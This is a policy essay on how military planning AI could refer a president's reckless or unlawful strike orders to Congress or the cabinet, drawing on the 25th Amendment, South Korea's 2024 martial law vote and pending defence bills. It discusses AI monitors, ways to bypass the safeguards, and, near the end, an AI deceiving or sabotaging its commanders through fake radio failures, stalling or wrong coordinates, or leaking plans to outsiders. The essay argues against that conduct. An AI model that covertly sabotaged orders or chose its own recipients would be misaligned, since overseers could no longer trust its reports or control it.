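1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, currently eight of fifteen, sign a written declaration that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". Congress may by law choose another body to replace the cabinet in this role, but has never done so.
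2. They send it to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The vice president immediately becomes acting president and can countermand the strike.
3. The president can take the powers back by writing to the same two people that no inability exists.
4. The vice president and a cabinet majority then have four days to disagree in writing. If they do, Congress must decide, and has to assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session.
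5. Congress has 21 days. Unless two-thirds of both chambers agree that the president is unable to serve, the president returns to power.

Nobody has ever used this procedure. In the air strike case, the vice president and eight cabinet members would have to agree in less than twelve hours, without the president hearing of it. The president cannot dismiss the vice president, but could start dismissing cabinet members before the eighth had signed. Lawyers disagree about whether their temporary replacements would have a vote. The wording also leaves some doubt about who is in charge during the four days after the president objects. Most scholars think it is the vice president, but if both claimed to be commander in chief, a general might still be unsure whose orders to follow.

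The amendment is also poorly suited to an unlawful order, as it was to Nixon's abuses, because it covers only whether the president is able to do the job. Congress proposed it in 1965, after President Kennedy's assassination, mainly with illness and injury in mind. The cabinet could still declare a president who calmly ordered an illegal strike unable to serve, since the amendment doesn't define inability. But if they could do that, eight secretaries and a vice president could also remove a president over any policy they strongly disliked, at least for a few weeks. Making the removal permanent would be hard because it would require two-thirds of both houses, whereas impeachment and conviction require a simple majority in the House and two-thirds in the Senate.

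Because the vice president and cabinet are part of the executive, the planning system could lawfully send them its forecast if officials had set it up to do so. The forecast would be poor evidence of the president's inability, though, since it would show that the strike was dangerous but nothing about the president's mind.

Lower officials are much weaker recipients of an objection because the president can dismiss them. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, the watchdog inside each large agency. Trump ignored this requirement in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, since Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The Supreme Court has also been strengthening the president's power to dismiss officials, and in May 2025 it let Trump keep members of two independent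 boards out of office while they sued. LawAI asks whether watchdogs can see enough of the executive branch and still stay independent of the president.

### South Korea's vote to lift martial law

A legislature can stop a head of government within hours if the constitution gives it a simple power to do so and enough soldiers hold back. At 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the state. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly asks for it, which meant 151 of 300.

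Yoon sent troops and police to prevent the vote. According to Asia Business Daily's translation of the later Constitutional Court ruling, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, he ordered the special forces and others to force the door open and drag out whoever was inside. He telephoned the national police chief six times. Some members climbed fences to get in.

I-CONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, reports that soldiers broke second-floor windows and entered the building at about 12:45 a.m. Staff held them off with fire extinguishers while television stations and phones broadcast the scene. At 1:01 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the soldiers began to leave soon afterwards. The cabinet formally lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m., six hours after the declaration.

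The Constitutional Court said that the Assembly had been able to vote thanks to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The Assembly's power to call for an end to martial law would not have been enough on its own. In 1952, President Syngman Rhee used military police to seize a bus carrying legislators even though the Assembly had made such a call (I-CONnect's *Symposium on South Korea's Martial Law Declaration*). The cabinet was little help in 2024 because Yoon only briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers just before the broadcast, which the court found was not a real discussion.

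Removing Yoon took longer. The first attempt to impeach him failed on December 7 when most of his party stayed away. On December 14 the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and he lost his powers at once, whereas an American president keeps them until the Senate convicts. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that Yoon asked the Constitutional Court to treat martial law as a political question. The court refused, and all eight judges voted to dismiss him on April 4, 2025, 111 days after receiving the case.

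A Seoul criminal court then sentenced Yoon to life in prison on February 19, 2026, for leading an insurrection. *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that the judges convicted him for sending troops to stop the Assembly from working. They did not treat the unlawful decree itself as the crime, because that might discourage presidents from using the army against a real threat. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, mainly for obstructing his arrest. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that Yoon is appealing the life sentence and expects a ruling on January 26, 2027.

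The last case was the closest to an escalatory order. On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, reduced from 30, for sending drones into North Korea. He wanted to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His defence minister received the same sentence, and the head of military counterintelligence ten years.

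This seriously limits the Korean example. Yoon announced martial law on television, so the Assembly knew about it and had the power to vote to end it. The drone flights were secret, and the Assembly's power over martial law did not cover them. The flights went ahead, and the punishment came two years later. A planning system given the order for the flights would have faced the same problem as the one given the order for the surprise air strike.

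The martial law rule is still a good one for law-following AI. Once a system had confirmed that at least 151 members had voted to lift martial law, it could refuse to help enforce it without having to judge whether Yoon's reasons were sound.

### Prime ministers and autocrats

A prime minister is easier to remove than a president, because parliament can do it for any reason, including bad judgement, even if the leader has broken no law. In Britain a simple majority of the House of Commons is enough, and James Callaghan's government fell in 1979 by 311 votes to 310. In Germany parliament must elect a new chancellor in the same vote, at least 48 hours after the motion, and this has succeeded only once, in 1982. But the vote does not itself cancel a military order, since a defeated prime minister often stays in office until a successor takes over and may be able to call an election instead of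 resigning.

Parliament also can't stop an order unless it hears about it first. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support military action in Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272, and gave up the plan. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered missile strikes on Syria without asking the Commons, as she was legally entitled to do. A majority could have removed her afterwards, but by then it was too late to stop the strikes.

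An autocracy may have no suitable recipient for an objection. A legislature whose members owe their seats to the leader will not overrule him, and judges he can dismiss are no more dependable. Sometimes a ruling group keeps enough power to remove the leader, as Soviet leaders did with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. But an AI system that took its objection to such a group would mostly be helping one faction against another, and it could not claim that the public had chosen either. Taking the objection to a foreign government would give that government the war plan. In such an autocracy, state AI could still refuse to commit obvious crimes, but it would have nowhere legitimate to take an objection to a reckless order.

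### AI that reports to Congress or obeys the courts

LawAI asks whether government AI could automatically report wrongdoing to Congress, update committees in real time, or comply with congressional subpoenas and court orders. The institute raises these as research questions and does not yet recommend any of these measures.

One of the main problems with the surprise strike is that Congress would not know about it. Automatic reports would fix this, and the president could not prevent them by dismissing an official. But the armed services committees have dozens of members and large staffs, and a leak could get the pilots killed. Constant updates would also include many plans that no president will order, so the committees might overlook the one that mattered. It would be safer for the system to tell the eight congressional leaders only that the president had confirmed an order despite a serious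 objection. They could then ask for a briefing. LawAI suggests something similar when it asks whether one AI system could audit another without revealing sensitive information.

Having a state AI comply automatically with subpoenas is a worse idea. A single committee chair could use them to collect every plan for a war with Iran. A committee's demand for documents may be too broad, and the executive is entitled to contest it, but if the system had already sent the documents, a court could not undo the disclosure.

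Court orders already bind the executive, so requiring government AI to obey them would not reduce the president's lawful power. It would also prevent officials from quietly ignoring a judge. Timing is the hard part. If an automated air force had received Justice Douglas's order in 1973, it would have stopped bombing Cambodia and started again the same day. Stopping was at least safe in that case, but halting an operation while troops on the ground depended on air support could kill people whom the judge never meant to endanger. A system could instead launch no new attacks and ask a human commander how to end those under way.

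Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes full logs of what government AI does, with automatic flags to something like the surveillance court or to congressional committees. It argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and keep records. The flags would concern suspicious behaviour by the AI itself. Extending them to a president's orders would be a much larger step, because the recipient would be investigating the commander in chief. Courts are also poorly suited to receiving such flags, since judges need a dispute between parties and a planning system is not a party. Committees can act on a warning without a lawsuit, so they are the better choice for an order that is reckless but lawful.

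All of these proposals face a long-running dispute over who controls secrets. In 1998 the Justice Department told Congress that lawmakers could not let employees bring them classified information without the executive's permission. In the whistleblower act later that year, Congress declared that it had a "need to know" about alleged wrongdoing. The courts have not settled the dispute, and presidents would surely apply the department's argument to software too.

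The table compares the possible recipients. For the American ones, it assumes that the objection concerns a secret strike.

| Recipient | What can it do about the order? | Can the leader dismiss its members? | May it see the plan? | How fast can it act? | Can state AI contact it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight congressional leaders | Learn of it and argue | No | If the executive shows them | Hours | No legal right |
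| Intelligence and armed services committees | Learn of it and press for limits | No | If the executive shows them | Days | No legal right |
| Full Congress | End a war by law | No | In a closed session | Weeks or months | No legal right |
| Federal court | Order a halt, but rarely does | No | If a case requires it | Hours to years | No, a person must sue |
| Surveillance court | Nothing, without a new law | No | Yes, for surveillance cases | Hours | No, government lawyers apply |
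| Vice president and cabinet | Take over and countermand it | Only the cabinet | Usually | Hours | If officials set it up |
| Inspectors general | Investigate it | Yes | Usually | Weeks | If officials set it up |
| South Korea's Assembly, on martial law | Require the president to end it | No | The decree is public | Hours | Not needed |
| Parliament with a confidence vote | Replace the prime minister | Sometimes, by calling an election | Rarely | Days | Depends on the country |

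### Should state AI wait for a statute?

There is a strong case that state AI should refer nothing outside the executive until a statute creates a channel for it. Whoever builds the channel decides who learns the government's war plans. If a developer trained its model to warn the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would be choosing which politicians heard first, and possibly which party. A human whistleblower makes a similar choice, but only once, under laws with protections and penalties, and can be questioned about it afterwards. A model could repeat the developer's choice in every office that used it, though neither voters nor their representatives had approved that choice.

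A channel without a statute would also be largely useless, because only a law can give the recipient a secure line, a deadline for answering and the power to delay the strike. Without these, the eight leaders would receive an alarming message and have no authority to act on it. South Korea's Assembly succeeded because the constitution already specified who could vote, how many votes were needed and what the president then had to do. Schlesinger's 1974 arrangement specified none of this, and the officers involved later disagreed about what it was.

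Presidents can veto statutes, and the president most likely to give a reckless order is probably also the least likely to sign a law that would expose it. Congress could attach the channel to an annual defense bill, as it did with the limits on the Yemen war, or pass it under a president who accepts it, and the law would then bind later presidents. It may be years before either happens. Until then, if a president ordered a reckless strike, the system could not report it to anyone outside the executive.

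That is a serious drawback, but an unauthorised channel would be worse. If one developer may send war plans to Congress because it distrusts a president, another may send them to a rival general or a friendly senator for the same reason. The public could not tell good channels from bad ones, because all of them would be secret.

The argument applies only to telling outsiders. A system does not need a new law to refuse to bomb a hospital, record its objection, or warn the officers about to carry out the order. Those officers already have the legal right to contact Congress or an inspector general, within the limits on classified information. In the twelve hours before the air strike, they could at least ask that the cabinet see the forecast.

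## How would a channel past the executive work, and how would it fail?

A workable channel would send a short notice to a few people named in law, hold the order for a few hours, and then let it go ahead unless someone with the power to stop it had done so. The most likely failure is that the president would bypass it. No American law creates such a channel for a president's orders, and the main bills on military AI now before Congress would not create one either.

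### One order, hour by hour

Suppose Congress has set up the channel by statute. At 6 p.m. the president tells the planning system to prepare the surprise air strike, with aircraft taking off at 6 a.m. The system checks the facts listed in the statute and finds that the order would begin hostilities with a country the United States is not fighting, that Congress has not authorised force against that country, and that no sensor has detected an attack. These facts show that Congress has had no say, but they do not prove that the strike is illegal, because presidents' lawyers often defend limited strikes that Congress has not voted on.

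The system first reports these facts to the president and the secretary of defense, along with its forecast of a wider war. This step would probably settle many doubtful orders, because the president would reconsider or point out something the system had missed. In this case, the president confirms the order at 7 p.m., which triggers a notice under the statute. The system has no discretion over whether to send it.

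For a strike that Congress has already authorised, the statute could instead require notice when the president confirms the order after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the responsible commander has objected in writing. The outside recipients would then learn of a reckless but lawful order because an experienced officer had opposed it. A forecast alone would not trigger the notice, so an enemy could not set it off by bluffing about retaliation.

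The notice goes over a secure line to the eight congressional leaders who are already briefed on the most sensitive covert operations. It also goes to the vice president, without whom the cabinet cannot take over. The secretary of defense and the White House counsel get copies at the same time. The notice gives the times of the order and the planned take-off, and states that Congress has not authorised the strike and that the president confirmed the order after a warning. It leaves out the country, the targets and the units. It also lists information the system may lack, such as secret intelligence or negotiations under way.

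While it waits, the system plans routes, fuel and rescue missions, all of which the president can still cancel, but it holds back the message that orders the squadrons to attack. The statute sets a four-hour pause, until 11 p.m., and requires the secretary to brief any recipient who asks within the first hour. The recipients can argue with the president, and the vice president can call the cabinet together.

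The wait ends early if the president withdraws the order, if sensors detect an attack, or if leaders of both parties agree to release the order. Otherwise the system sends the message at 11 p.m., even if nobody has answered. The aircraft can still take off on time because their crews have spent the evening preparing. The pause would delay the strike only if the president wanted it sooner than the preparations and the four-hour wait allowed.

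### Notify, pause or stop

The four-hour pause is the middle of three possible settings.

| Setting | What happens to the order | Which orders it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and continue | It goes ahead while the recipients read the notice | Urgent orders, and operations already under way | The warning may come too late |
| Pause for a fixed time | It waits some hours, then goes ahead | A conventional first strike with no deadline | Each false alarm wastes time |
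| Stop until a recipient agrees | It has no effect without consent | First use of nuclear weapons, or troops sent against the legislature | An absent or hostile recipient can block a lawful order |

The annual defence law already contains a mild example of notify and continue. The fiscal 2026 version requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives its review policy for autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A notice with the same deadline would be useless for the air strike, which would be over within a day.

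Congress is also considering a rule closer to the third setting, though it covers a withdrawal rather than an escalation. A summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee describes a ban on reducing American forces in Korea until the secretary of defense certifies to Congress that the cut is in the national interest. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two commanders would assess the risks independently. Because the secretary works for the president, the rule would do more to make the administration explain a cut than to prevent one.

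A fixed pause is easier to defend in court than a veto. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court distinguished the veto it struck down from a rule it had accepted in 1941, which made new court procedures wait while Congress considered passing a law against them. A president would reply that a commander in chief's orders are different from court procedures. That objection has some force, but it is stronger against a law that lets someone else veto the order.

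Retaliation is usually exempt because there is no time for anything else. A missile from Russia takes half an hour to arrive, an eighth of the four-hour pause, and an enemy that knew about the pause would have a reason to attack and finish before it ended. There is also less of a question to refer, since the attack has already settled whether the country is at war. The exemption should depend on sensors, as in Representative Peters's bill.

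A false warning could still trigger an exemption based on sensors. If a training tape looked like a missile attack, as happened in 1979, the order to retaliate would skip the pause even though that order most needed one. The system could send the notice without delaying the order, but the recipients could do very little in half an hour, so the main safeguard would still be operators who question the warning.

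### Software that refuses and refers

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which specifies both refusal and referral. A register ties each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. A separate rule-checker, the "legal interlock", checks each action against signed instructions before the system takes it. For a military system, these instructions include the rules of engagement and the mission plan.

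If the system proposes an attack outside those limits, the rule-checker either denies it or refers it to an identified commander with an exact description of the attack. If the commander approves, the rule-checker carries out only that action. The instructions can also require a commander and a legal officer to approve certain attacks separately. In a drone that has lost its radio link, a chip enforces the limits, and the drone's authority to act expires at the time or boundary set before launch.

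The rule-checker issues referrals, so the AI cannot create, suppress or get around them. This would also be good in a channel past the executive, because the AI could not invent a reason to call Congress in order to stop a strike, or keep quiet so that one went ahead.

But the referral goes to a commander, and no commander can overrule the president. If the surprise strike was within the limits the president had approved, the rule-checker would not refer it. The design could send referrals outside the executive if Congress first passed a law providing for it, because the system's instructions can give effect to whatever legislation is in force when it acts. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and the simulations meant to measure how much the design reduces unlawful acts are still to come.

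### How many alarms would be false?

Any automatic channel will send some notices about lawful orders. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose, for illustration, that 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful and that the system flags 95% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones.

| For every 1,000 orders | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Lawful | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |
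| All | 20.93 | 979.07 | 1,000 |

The system flags about 21 orders, and on average fewer than one of them is unlawful, so only about 1 flag in 22 is correct. Lawful orders are so much more common than unlawful ones that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags.

Whether this is tolerable depends on what a flag does. Suppose a headquarters issues 10,000 orders a year. If each flag only sent a confidential notice to a lawyer, the lawyer would read about 209 a year, or four a week. At an hour each, finding the nine or ten unlawful orders would take about five weeks' work, which seems worthwhile. If each flag instead halted the order for four hours, the system would delay about 200 lawful operations a year, for a total of 800 hours. Some of those operations would be rescues or air defence, and people could die during a four-hour delay.

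So most flags should only send a notice to a lawyer, and the pause should apply to a narrow class of orders. The channel for the surprise strike covers only orders to start a new conflict and orders that a senior officer has opposed in writing. If 1 in 20 of these were unlawful, about 71% of the same system's flags would be correct. A president gives few such orders, so false alarms might delay one lawful strike in several years.

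A second check would also help. If two models had to flag an order before it paused, and their mistakes were independent, the share of flags that were correct would rise from about 5% to 69% among ordinary orders, but the pair would catch 90% of unlawful orders instead of the 95% that one model would catch. Two copies of the same model would help much less. Blycha and colleagues suggest running an AI monitor on a different model from the agent it monitors.

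### Ways around the system

A president who did not want the notice sent could order engineers to remove the rule, switch to a model without it, or bypass the software by telephoning a commander. Switching models is getting easier. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers more quickly.

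The best remedy is to make using the channel a condition of the order, not just a feature of one model. Sending the notice would produce a receipt, which officers would need before launching a strike covered by the statute. An order given by telephone would come without a receipt, so a commander would have a clear legal reason to hold it, whatever he thought of the president. Changing the software would also trigger a notice to the same nine people. Blycha and colleagues go further and would have an unauthorised update cancel a system's authority to act. That would be safe for a planning system but could be dangerous for one defending a ship.

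A president could still dismiss a commander who asks for the receipt and find one who does not. But the president would then have to break a clear rule in front of several witnesses, each of whom would know that the missing receipt could later become evidence. That would deter some presidents, though not one who expected to pardon the witnesses.

### Recipients who take sides or stay silent

Some congressional leaders will respond to the notice out of partisan interest. Those from the president's party may ignore it to avoid embarrassing the president, while those from the other party may treat a routine false alarm as a scandal. Forethought expects Congress to have more incentive to oversee government AI when the president's opponents control Congress. That is probably true, but the same incentive would tempt those opponents to use the channel for partisan ends.

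Sending the notice to both parties at the same moment removes the advantage of hearing first. Any one recipient can demand a briefing, so the president's allies cannot suppress the notice. The order goes ahead after four hours, so nobody can block it by refusing to answer the phone. A log shows who opened the notice and when, so a leader who did nothing would have to explain that later.

Still, a law that gets a warning to officials cannot make them act on it. If the vice president and the cabinet support the strike, and the leaders of Congress are afraid to challenge it, no one will try to stop it during the four hours.

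### False evidence and leaks

An adversary could try to provoke a pause when delay would help it most. It would find the triggers for the surprise strike hard to exploit, because it cannot forge an act of Congress or an American commander's written objection. But it could try to disguise its own attack, for instance by making sabotage look like an accident, so that no sensor recorded an attack and the exemption for retaliation did not apply.

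The system's rule against obvious crimes is easier to exploit. An enemy could paint hospital markings on a barracks and plant fake patient records online. Blycha and colleagues would have the rule-checker reject intelligence whose origin it cannot verify. That would exclude the fake records but not the painted markings, because a satellite photograph of the fake hospital would be genuine and its origin verifiable. A human analyst would need to review such cases quickly, and the statute should allow only one pause for each operation so that an enemy could never gain more than four hours.

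Leaks are a more ordinary risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns of a notice has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in time to matter. With nine recipients, the chance of a leak is about 4%. If each recipient tells two aides, the chance rises to about 13%. Keeping the aides out would avoid that increase, but nine busy people would then have to judge a war plan without their experts.

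Leaving the country and targets out of the notice limits the damage. But even without those details, the notice would reveal that the United States might start a war within hours, and a hostile intelligence service could learn that much by seeing nine people hurry to secure telephones. Regular drills would help, because outsiders could not tell a drill from a real notice. Some risk to the pilots would remain, and Congress would have to decide that an outside warning was worth that risk.

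### Officials who leave it to the machine

The channel could also fail if officials stop objecting because they expect the system to flag problems. A lawyer may assume an order is fine because it wasn't flagged or, after twenty false flags in a row, approve the next flagged order without reading it.

Relying on the machine might do no harm if it caught nearly every unlawful order, but it will do worse on disguised ones, such as an attack on a hospital that arrives as a list of coordinates. Suppose it catches 30% of these and alert officials independently catch half, so that together they catch 65%. If the officials stop looking because they have the machine, only 30% are caught, fewer than the officials would have caught without it. The system's failure to object is also poor evidence that an order is wise. Vincent notes research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers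 tend to favour rapid escalation when time is short.

Blycha and colleagues would record each approval against a named person, and would narrow the AI's authority or require a second approver if too many referrals arrived at once. They concede that their design cannot control how carefully a reviewer pays attention. It would help, and be easy, for the planning general and the lawyer to write down their own views before seeing the system's, and for commanders to occasionally slip a plainly unlawful order into an exercise to see who objects. Exercises get people used to objecting, but they cannot show what those people would do if the president gave a real order.

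### What the AI itself may not do

Supporters and critics of such a channel could agree that the AI should use only channels that the law has set up in advance and that the executive knows about. Under that limit, the AI may not choose its own recipient, such as a journalist. It also may not deceive anyone or sabotage the order by pretending that a radio has failed, slowing its calculations until the deadline passes, or giving the aircraft the wrong coordinates. It may refuse an obvious crime, but it has to do so openly.

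Critics such as Joel Thayer, who objects to companies holding a veto over lawful operations, would get a system whose behaviour the government can predict and Congress has approved. The system would also give supporters a warning that reaches someone outside the executive. Someone who thinks the president should control the whole executive might still object, but to the statute rather than to how the AI behaves.

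The obvious objection is that the limit leaves the AI helpless where the law provides nothing. If Congress has never created the channel, or a president has shut Congress down, an AI that is confident the strike will begin a catastrophic and illegal war can only warn the people planning it. A human officer in that position might lie, delay or leak the plan, and historians might later approve.

Given the false-alarm figures, a system that sabotaged every order it flagged would wreck about 21 lawful operations for each unlawful one it stopped. Its honest warnings would also lose their value, because a president or vice president who knew that it lied when it thought the stakes were high enough could dismiss its forecast as another trick. And a widely used model would be ready to lie in every headquarters that ran it, including those where its judgement was wrong.

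This reply would be weaker if systems were almost never mistaken. It also leaves the risk that a system will someday carry out an unlawful order that a small lie would have stopped. Accepting that risk is still better than allowing every military AI to deceive its commanders, because nobody yet knows how to limit the permission to the right cases.

### What American law requires now

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can meet that standard by deciding to deploy the weapon, without steering it. The directive is a department policy, and Forethought points out that it could be rescinded at any time. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the department to rewrite it within 90 days and to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". By November,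 Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of a new version. The American chain of command begins with the president, so the phrase gives a system no reason to hold a president's order.

Congress may put firmer rules into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, intervene and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets and comply with the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon would track failures and near misses. The text also prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

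The House version is much looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the human commanders who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. A list of provisions from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still a committee text. The final wording could differ from both.

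*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) presents both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which is different from checking the president. The surprise strike could go ahead with all of these requirements met, because a human has made the decision, an identified commander is responsible, and the operators can intervene. The duty to comply with the law of armed conflict would apply whoever gave the order, but it doesn't designate anyone outside the executive to receive reports of a violation. An officer could even use the rule on manual control to override a pause, so a statute creating the channel would need to say whether the pause or manual control takes priority.

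Existing law also misses systems with few users. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A planning system used by a few dozen officers would not qualify, however dangerous its work. The act also set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including guardrails against misuse. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and would be a sensible place to address orders from the head of government.

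In the autumn of 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill to regulate companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Vincent reports that it would generally cover contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These contractors would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of judging it significant. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

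These reports about AI behaviour would go to the Pentagon, so nobody outside the executive would learn from them what the executive itself was doing. The reporting requirement could also interfere with an outside channel. Companies must report behaviour that includes evading safeguards and taking "unprompted autonomous actions", and a company might worry that a lawful notice to Congress counted as such an action. Congress could avoid this by exempting notices that a statute requires.

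None of these measures contains a rule for a case in which the president gives the doubtful order.

### Who would check that it worked

Even a good statute would need people to test the systems and investigate when a notice failed to arrive. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. The report, *Artificial Intelligence*, records 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. In August 2025 the department moved its AI office, whose head had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief.

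That office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the office was unlikely to fill the rest while it reorganised. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

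The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's independent testing office test AI weapons, but that office has also shrunk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Thirty people could probably test one planning system properly, including whether its notices arrive. They could hardly do the same for every autonomous weapon and retest each one whenever a supplier updated the model. Secrecy makes the work harder. The Marine Corps told the auditors that its tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where a planning system would run.
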